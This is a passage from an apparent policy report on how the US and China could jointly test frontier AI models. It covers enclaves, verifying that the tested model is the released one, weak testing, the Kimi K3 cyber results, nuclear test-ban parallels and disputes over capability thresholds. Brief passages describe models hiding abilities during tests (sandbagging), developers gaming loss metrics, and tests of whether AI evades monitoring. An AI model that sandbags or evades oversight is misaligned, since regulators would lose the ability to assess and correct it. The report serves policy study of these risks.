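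Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from the slower processors, and the team expected a version on suitable graphics chips to be far cheaper. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model outside the enclave. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop like that could make a model look safer than the version people use.

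In March, CAISI (2026) signed an agreement with OpenMined to research ways to test AI when the data, the model or the questions have to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement mentions no foreign partner, and the uses it names are measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity.

The most realistic trial so far took place in 2026, when Google supplied a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an American institute that evaluates AI, tested it on secret AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own secret prompts about harmful content.

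This was an advance because both the model and the questions were secret. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and the system included a part that outsiders could not rebuild to check. Google also ran the data centre and the services that confirmed the enclave was genuine, so it helped to verify a test of its own model. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement, but a Chinese ministry would be much less likely to accept a similar one.

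The trial also used a small model on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, a setup Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and both would surely take longer between Washington and Beijing.

### Checking that the right model took the test

A state could run an honest test on the wrong model, such as a weaker version than the one its companies sell or a version with stricter safeguards. Self-reported results are easy to arrange, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as providing very little confidence on their own.

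In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the enclave fingerprints the model, the questions and the testing code, and binds those fingerprints to the score in a signed public record. When someone later uses the model through a second enclave, that enclave runs the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the record.

However, developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, and even a harmless correction produces a new fingerprint. A secure log of every change could show that the released model differed only slightly from the tested one. Engineers would still have to agree on how much change to allow, because even a small amount of retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

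Testers can make a cruder check by repeating some of the questions on the public version of a model and comparing the scores. Chinese officials would find this difficult with the leading American models because access from China is limited.

None of these methods would reveal a stronger model that a state had never declared. A joint test can at best show that the models both sides know about are as safe as their owners say. Intelligence agencies might notice an undeclared model if companies used it widely enough to affect the economy, but they would have more trouble if a government used it only for hacking or for developing better AI. Whistleblowers might also help.

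### Deliberately weak testing

Even when it tests the right model, a government could get a reassuring result by not trying very hard. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report failure. If the attempts are independent, a tester who allows ten will see at least one success about 65% of the time. Both reports would be accurate, so testers have to state the number of attempts beside the score.

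Weak testing is not always dishonest. UK AISI wrote that its results probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to bring out their best performance. But a government might also test weakly on purpose, to make its own models look safe or a rival's models look far behind.

The two sides could agree on a minimum testing effort and include it in the plan they fingerprint. They could also compare their skill by testing the same open-weight model. If American testers got it to score 60% and Chinese testers got it to score 40%, the Chinese team would know it had missed something. A good result would show that a team could test well, but not that it would do so when testing its own country's best model.

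An enclave offers a stronger check because testers can bring their own methods as well as their own questions. American testers could try their best prompts on a closed Chinese model without seeing its weights or revealing the prompts, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American model. Neither side would then have to rely on how hard the other tried. The blacked-out code would need especially careful checking, since each side would be running secret instructions on the other's most valuable software.

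That would not solve the problem of a model that hides an ability, whether because its developer trained it to or on its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of this behaviour, offers no statistical guarantee that testers can detect it. It may be impossible to prove that testers have seen everything a sufficiently advanced AI model can do.

Talking to the other side's testers may provide some indirect evidence. Sheehan argues that officials can often tell from a serious conversation whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it. They don't need to trust its intentions to do this. An evasive answer about how many attempts a team allows, or how it checks for faults, would be informative even if the published score looked fine.

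### Open-weight models and the test of Kimi K3

Many of these problems disappear with open-weight models. Testers run them on their own computers, so the questions never reach the developer. Anyone can confirm from the file's fingerprint that two teams tested the same model, and the developer cannot stop a rival government from testing it as hard as it likes. NIST's list of publications for 2026 covers four Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

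The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows how much a rival can learn about a model and why having the weights matters. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, and their report mentions no help from Moonshot. They ran only a limited set of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The report doesn't explain further, but testers who depend on someone else's servers have good reason to hold back their secret test questions.

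Kimi K3 scored about 32% on ExploitBench, the public test of browser attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The estimate of its overall cyber ability was uncertain because it was based on ExploitBench alone, which has only 41 tasks.

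TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. With the weights, other governments can repeat the public parts of the test and add their own. Repeating the public parts need not cost much. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at the same simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

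China could not have made the same comparison. CAISI has access to closed American models without their extra filters through voluntary agreements with their developers, and a Chinese institute is unlikely to get such an agreement.

The two governments could still begin with open-weight models from both countries, including American ones such as Beam and GPT-OSS-120B. Each could test the models with its own secret questions on its own computers, and the two could then compare scores. Neither would need an enclave, a go-between or the other's permission. The main drawback is that the results would come late. If open models remain several months behind the best closed ones, the closed models will usually have had a dangerous ability for some time before both governments can test for it.

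## Setting the danger threshold and deciding what follows from a result

Even if American and Chinese testers run the same test on the same model and agree on every figure, they still have to decide whether the model is too dangerous. They can't decide this from the score alone, because setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

### One bridge, two weight limits

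Imagine a road bridge over the river between two states, P and Q. Engineers from both states examine it together. They agree that it would probably collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, with a 95% margin of error of 5 tonnes either way.

P sets a limit of 32 tonnes. Q sets a limit of 34 tonnes because a full milk tanker weighs 33 tonnes and the detour takes four hours. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the bridge is too weak for a lorry at the limit is about 1 in 1,200 under P's rule and 1 in 110 under Q's. Both states have read the engineers' report correctly, but Q is willing to take a bigger risk so that its milk tankers can use the bridge.

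If each state had its own bridge of the same design, neither state's limit would endanger the other. On a shared bridge, P's lower limit does little to protect its drivers, since a tanker from Q's side could bring the bridge down with them on it. P's own dairies would also complain that their competitors could carry more, and P might raise its limit to match.

Once one government allows a company to publish the weights of an open-weight AI model, people in both countries can download them, so the looser threshold in effect applies to everyone. With a closed model, one country's threshold affects the other somewhat less, because the developer can refuse foreign customers, but a criminal in the developer's country can still use the model to attack a computer abroad.

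Different thresholds also do no harm as long as no model scores between them. If P restricts models that score above 60% on a hacking test and Q restricts those above 75%, both will allow a model that scores 40% and restrict one that scores 90%. They could adopt 75% as a shared limit and let P be stricter at home. That would protect P only if it could tolerate unrestricted foreign models that score 70%.

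### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on a numerical limit for the size of underground nuclear tests, then spent years arguing about whether the Soviets were keeping to it. A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left underground tests of any size legal. Both countries carried on with them intensively, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a participant in the later talks. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests from the end of March 1976 to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

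The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. It restricted work on large warheads and left both sides free to test smaller ones, but no law of physics makes a 151-kiloton test dangerous and a 149-kiloton test safe. Both governments accepted the limit, and their dispute was about how to measure a test's yield.

#### Turning an earthquake reading into kilotons

An underground explosion shakes the ground, so seismologists in other countries can record its magnitude. They convert magnitude into yield, the explosive force, with the formula

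m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, log is the logarithm to base 10, and a and b are constants for the test site. To find the constants, seismologists need explosions of known yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explain that the US had declassified enough yields to work out the relationship for its Nevada site. The Soviet Union had not done the same for its main site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

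The upper mantle beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the mantle beneath Semipalatinsk does, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk. The seismologist John Murphy published constants for both sites.

| Site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | Yield implied by a magnitude of 6.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (hard rock) | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 | 464 kilotons |
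| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 | 149 kilotons |

Suppose a Soviet test registers 6.08. With the Semipalatinsk constants, log Y is (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about 2.17, which gives a yield of 149 kilotons. With the Nevada constants, log Y is (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which gives 464 kilotons. The same reading could therefore come from a legal test or from one about three times the limit.

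American officials allowed for some difference between the sites, but experts disagreed about how much to allow. Small errors mattered because overstating the magnitude by 0.1 at Semipalatinsk raises the estimated yield by 36%, which would make a legal test of 130 kilotons look like an illegal one of 177.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the 150-kiloton limit. But seismologists who used a different kind of wave to correct for the geology found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. That is what one would expect from a country testing up to a limit it meant to obey. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* instead used the geology's distortion of seismic waves, known as "path bias", as an argument against the treaty itself.

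In 1988, the US Congress's technology research office, OTA, treated the accuracy of yield estimates as a technical question, and then considered how the answer bore on the political debate over whether the treaty was verifiable. A measurement with a known error can be good enough for one senator and not for another.

#### The Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists used a hydrodynamic method, which works because a more powerful explosion sends out a faster shock wave. In the American version, called CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, describes such methods as more intrusive than seismic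 ones. Foreign scientists have to bring equipment close to a weapon, whereas a seismometer can be on another continent.

The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) used seismic waves to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, close to the on-site figures. The estimate relied on curves that seismologists had worked out before the experiment, so the comparison was a fair test of the curves.

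The experiment showed that the two sides could measure each other's tests at close range and that seismologists had a good formula for Semipalatinsk. But one explosion couldn't prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal. More supporting evidence came after the Cold War, when Russia announced some of its old yields. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) describes a newer Semipalatinsk formula that fits those yields very well.

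The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, more than 16 years after its signature. The final rules included seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the two countries agreed to exchange data on their testing programmes. Such data can improve yield estimates. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, treated the Nevada site as if it were a little-known foreign site. His estimates nearly always became more precise when he compared only explosions in similar conditions, such as their position relative to the water table.

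#### Where the comparison with AI fails

American and Chinese testers could copy the experiment by testing the same open-weight models and comparing their scores, as the previous section described. That would help them distinguish differences between models from differences between testing methods. But while better instruments can bring testers closer to an explosion's true yield, a model's danger has no single true value, because it also depends on who uses the model, with what tools and behind which safeguards.

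A government chooses the size of a nuclear bomb before testing it, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and someone may find a way to make it more capable a year later. An underground nuclear explosion also sends waves through the whole planet, even if the government wants to keep the test secret, while a closed model on a company's servers gives outsiders nothing comparable to measure.

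Another problem is that within a year, an AI test may become too easy to be informative. Washington and Moscow could argue about the same 150-kiloton threshold for 14 years because a bomb of that size was as dangerous in 1988 as in 1974.

### Red lines without numbers

Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on some limits for AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

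- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Testers could score the line on copying fairly directly. The other lines depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". For example, the results of the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling of beginners' success. Two scientists who had signed the statement could disagree about whether that result showed substantial help.

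AI companies have set similar limits for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. States taking this approach would have to judge separately which risks are intolerable and which safeguards are sufficient. The second judgement would reopen the dispute over whether removable safeguards on open-weight models should count.

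These company rules are if-then commitments, which require the developer to act if a model reaches a certain ability. Sixteen companies, including China's Z.ai, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, points out that people with very different expectations about AI can support conditional commitments. This should appeal to rival governments, because an official who thinks the danger is decades away gives up little by promising to act when it arrives. The weak point is determining whether a model has reached the specified ability. Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to become reliable enough for this.

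### Defining a "genuine security threat"

A Chinese broadcaster and an American think tank have proposed starting by defining what counts as a security threat. In a post before the September talks that many observers took as a signal of China's conditions, the state broadcaster CCTV called on the two sides to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere competition over technology. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommended that the two governments use the September dialogue to define such a threat together. The definition would start narrow, could expand later, and would identify dangers serious enough to require slowing AI development.

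The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This suggests that someone in China has raised the idea, but the Center does not say who, so the mention does not amount to a formal offer from Beijing.

A joint definition would help by giving each side a reason to leave ordinary product rivalry out of the talks. But one ability can be both a threat and a product. A model that finds software flaws helps criminals, but companies will also pay for it to check their own code. When Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, an American official could have called that a security threat. A Chinese official could have answered that the leading American models were better at the same task, and that Washington was worried about a competitor.

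The two governments would need to define "genuine security threat" by a measurable result. For instance, they might say that a model qualifies if an unskilled person can use it to complete a specified network attack in more than half of attempts. They could still disagree about "half", but they would be arguing about a specific number. The Center for American Progress concedes that a government that doesn't want a definition can always find a reason to reject one.

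In the same post, CCTV set a second condition, that the US must first show that any rules also bind American companies. It asked whether Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and subject them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress considers much of this condition already met. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. A Chinese official might reply that these are the actions of individual states and that the federal government's rules for advanced models are still secret.

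### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over a yardstick

Two American competitors are now having a similar argument about how to set a limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

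Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The higher the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. A model that gave the correct token a 50% probability every time would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 0.69 in this example.

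Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. This is another if-then commitment, but an unusual one, because its condition is not a named danger.

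OpenAI also published the scores of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would take about 11 months to pass through the window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change in pace may be a quirk of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of text for the test. If the new pace is real, several models could cross a limit during the year that two governments took to negotiate it.

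#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that loss measures only the first of two stages in a model's training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

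| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

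Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a 25% probability, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50%, so it also gives the whole word a 25% probability, but its loss per token is only 0.69. The two models predict the word equally well, yet the second looks far closer to a limit, much as the same bomb looked larger at Semipalatinsk.

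Developers could fix that problem by measuring loss per character on the same text. American and Chinese developers would then have to agree on the text, and English software documentation and Chinese novels might each favour a different country's models. They would also have to keep the text secret. OpenAI used its own computer code as the text, which it is unlikely to give to a competitor.

#### How far apart the two companies are

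Kaplan is right that loss alone would be a bad limit, and the strongest evidence is OpenAI's own data. But Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so they disagree less than it first appears. Both want shared limits that use loss as one measure among several.

Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers, but they have the same problems that make benchmarks hard to share. A capability index depends on which tests go into it and how well the testers prompt the model, whereas loss is relatively simple to calculate.

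The speed of research inside a company is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of its research is done by AI, and a plan to let independent evaluators work inside the company. METR has already done one such evaluation, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its testers saw confidential evidence and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the report, saying it could help other developers. An American company that won't show such evidence to its American competitors seems very unlikely to show it to a Chinese ministry.

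Commercial interests may also influence the choice of metric. Anthropic would look worse on a simple comparison of perplexity per token, so it had a reason to object, although its main argument does not depend on that. Two companies in the same city, with similar fears about AI and the same government, have not yet agreed on what to measure, so the United States and China should expect to take longer.

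### How consequences affect the test

OpenAI's proposal left out the details most likely to cause disagreement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. An earlier agreement also placed few demands on companies. In September, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

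The more a bad result would cost a company, the more the company can justify spending to change it. Suppose failing a test would delay a release by three months and cost the company $2 billion in sales. Raising its chance of passing by ten percentage points would then be worth $200 million, far more than most tests cost to run. The company could hire experts to find fault with the questions, ask for weaker prompts, or persuade its government to veto the items its model failed. These efforts would not be worthwhile if a bad result led only to a meeting between scientists.

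Restrictions on AI models have already been costly for American companies. According to the Center for American Progress, US export controls kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government's unpublished framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration reportedly considered acting against them, but American technology companies objected, and it had not acted by September. If a joint test could lead the administration to reconsider, Chinese developers and their American customers would both have a reason to dispute the results.

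If Washington used a bad result to justify tighter chip controls, Chinese officials would treat every question in the test as part of a trade negotiation. An offer to relax the controls for models that passed would also give China a reason to run weak tests on its own models. Finance and trade officials already run the AI dialogue, so they may be tempted to link test results to chip controls.

A threshold that stops a company from building its next model would be the most burdensome. OpenAI said publicly that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Governments also worry about falling behind each other. Bessent rejected a pause that month because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". A joint threshold could in principle address his objection, but only if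 each side could check that the other had stopped.

If results had no consequences, states would report them more honestly, but the results would be less useful. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had no automatic penalty, only a duty to consult and answer questions, and the two sides still argued for years because an accusation of cheating was damaging in itself. A sensible compromise would be to increase the consequences in steps as scores rise. A worrying score might oblige both sides to repeat the test and brief each other. A higher one might require stronger safeguards, and only the highest would delay a release. Most disputes would then be about results with minor consequences, at least until models became much more dangerous.

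Both governments would have to accept the same steps for their own companies, which is roughly what CCTV asked for. The steps would work differently for open and closed models. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For an open model, the most important consequence of a result would be a delayed release, which requires testing before publication. However, the easiest models for the two governments to test together are open-weight models that have already been published.

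## Who could write and run a shared test

Whoever writes a shared test must be acceptable to both governments, know how to test advanced AI models, and have permission to handle secrets. Somebody with authority must also be willing to act on the result. No existing body meets all these conditions.

| Possible author | Members | How it decides | Technical skill | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
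| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both must agree | None of its own | Each side controls its own |
| International Network, widened | Ten current members plus China | By agreement | High | Some, through members' deals with companies |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including both countries' | Consensus, then a vote | Good on procedures | Little, since it publishes its standards |
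| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Nearly every government, plus companies | Usually consensus | Mostly in telecoms | Little |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Joint reports | Strong on research | Little |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states, including China | No voting rule reported | Unproven | Unproven |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Researchers from both countries | Whoever agrees signs | High | Very little |
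| A go-between, such as Singapore or the UK | One third country | As the two governments arrange | High | Depends on trust |

### The US-China dialogue

The official dialogue is the obvious place to start, because only the two governments can commit themselves to a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But the dialogue has no testers, and the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, showed that this is a problem.

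A White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side in Geneva, while the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither delegation had the backing of an institution with both the skill and the authority to deal with advanced models, and that this was the main reason the channel did not continue after the change of president.

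The leaders are better matched now, since Scott Bessent and He Lifeng both run economic policy and know each other from trade talks. But neither runs an agency that tests AI. Asia Society says that the Treasury has rarely had a large role in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. It also warns that China's negotiators may not control the security, military and industrial bodies that matter most. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff even the channel for AI incidents, which would need far fewer people than a joint test.

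### Finding CAISI's counterpart in China

CAISI is the natural American choice to write the test. It has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, and it has agreements with the leading American companies. China has no single equivalent agency.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese researchers launched in February 2025, sounds most similar to CAISI. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do. An invitation from CAISI to CnAISDA would therefore leave open which institutions should take part.

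*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of public sources from before CnAISDA existed, recommends CAICT as a partner for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Lab for technical research and evaluations, and the committee TC260 for standards. It suggests the Tsinghua institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, among others, for international cooperation. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing academy on an export blacklist, which would make working with it awkward.

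For a test of dangerous capabilities, the Shanghai AI Lab looks like the best match, because it has already published tests of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. CAICT, part of the industry ministry, is closer to the government, but much of its testing concerns ordinary product security. Neither decides whether a chatbot may launch in China; the Cyberspace Administration does. CAISI has a similar weakness, since it can recommend but not forbid. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because in both countries power belongs to people who lack the skill to run the tests.

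Secrecy widens the gap. Since April 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. Those specialists would be very useful in writing a test on weapons, but they are among the people least free to talk to a Chinese laboratory. According to Asia Society, Chinese testers do not seem to have comparable arrangements for classified work.

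#### Turnover in Washington

A Chinese partner could also reasonably wonder who will be running CAISI next year. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, so the pause was short or incomplete, but even a short pause could end a joint test if it came just as results were due.

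The two sides also have little practice working together. Asia Society writes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at conferences both attended. The Chinese side has also become harder to reach. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused in July to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, who had arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

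### Adding China to the International Network

The International Network has the most relevant experience because it has run three joint exercises and published a guide to good practice in July 2026. If China joined, its testers could use procedures that already work instead of spending a year developing them.

China looks unlikely to become a full member of the Network soon. CAISI has said it will promote American interests there, and members might share less of their code and records if China could see them. But China objects to groups that exclude it. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service. She was asked about a supply-chain agreement between the US and nine other countries, but the objection would apply equally to a testing network that excludes China.

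China could join one exercise without joining the Network. Members already choose which exercises to join, and the US did not take part in most of the work in 2025. That year Australia graded the Mandarin answers. A Chinese laboratory could separately grade the same answers, and the members could see how often it agreed with the Australians. The prompts would be public ones about fraud or privacy, so no one would have to reveal a dangerous question.

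### Standards bodies and the United Nations

Both countries already belong to the committee on AI run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has produced standards on terminology, risk management and how organisations should manage AI. It could probably write a good standard for reporting how many attempts a model had, or for checking an AI grader against human graders. But ISO standards usually take about three years to write, and they are unsuitable for secret questions because ISO publishes them.

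Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, considers standardised assessments one of the more promising areas for cooperation between the United States and China. He expects the work to be mostly technical, or to consist of approving standards so that each country accepts certain assessments. Such acceptance is plausible for an ordinary business chatbot, but it is much less plausible that an American security agency would accept a Chinese certificate that a model cannot help with a cyberattack.

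The ITU, a UN agency that sets telecoms standards, has an even wider membership. Its standards are voluntary, but many developing countries use them, so companies have a commercial reason to influence what they contain. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition. American officials have worried about capture ever since, and the Trump administration told agencies in its 2025 AI plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Chinese officials can point to CAISI's instructions, which include securing American dominance of standards. Each country therefore suspects, with some evidence, that the other uses technical committees to help its own industry.

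The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. Its members serve as individuals and write reports on existing research. They could judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but the panel does not run tests or set rules. The American vote would also make it hard for CAISI to accept the panel as the test's author.

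#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The agreement describes an independent organisation, based in Shanghai, that will make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report does not mention tests or a voting rule.

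WAICO could help spread testing skills to countries that have few of their own. It is a poor candidate for a US-China test, because American officials are very unlikely to hand questions or models to an organisation that China launched and hosts. WAICO and the International Network could still use the same published method. That would help a country such as Indonesia, which will use both American and Chinese models, compare the results.

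Such countries may also resent a test written only by the two AI powers. At WAICO's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That objection is weaker for a narrow test covering pathogens than for a general definition of safe AI, because most countries would want the pathogen test whoever wrote it.

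### Standards that American and Chinese companies wrote

Companies from the two countries have already worked together on test standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva, released two such standards at an event alongside a UN meeting. One covers the security of generative AI applications, and the other covers attacks on large language models.

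Researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other organisations wrote the standard on applications, and its reviewers came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent. Ant Group employees wrote the standard on language models, and its reviewers came from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, among others. The companies mostly reviewed each other's drafts, which is easier than agreeing on every line together, but their governments have not done even that much.

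The standard on language models sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from random attempts with no knowledge to attacks by someone who can see its inner workings. Testers then report how often the attacks succeed. American and Chinese engineers can agree on how much access an attacker had without agreeing on politics. However, the success rate also depends on what counts as a harmful answer, and companies in the two countries must follow different laws on that.

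The standards are good evidence that engineers from rival countries can write a procedure together, but there is little evidence that the standards changed how governments test. The published work of CAISI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the International Network relies mainly on other question sets and tools, though companies may have used the standards privately. The existence of the standards is also weak evidence that anyone will use them, because they are voluntary and an employee who reviews a document does not commit an employer to follow it, let alone a government.

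### Unofficial dialogues and go-betweens

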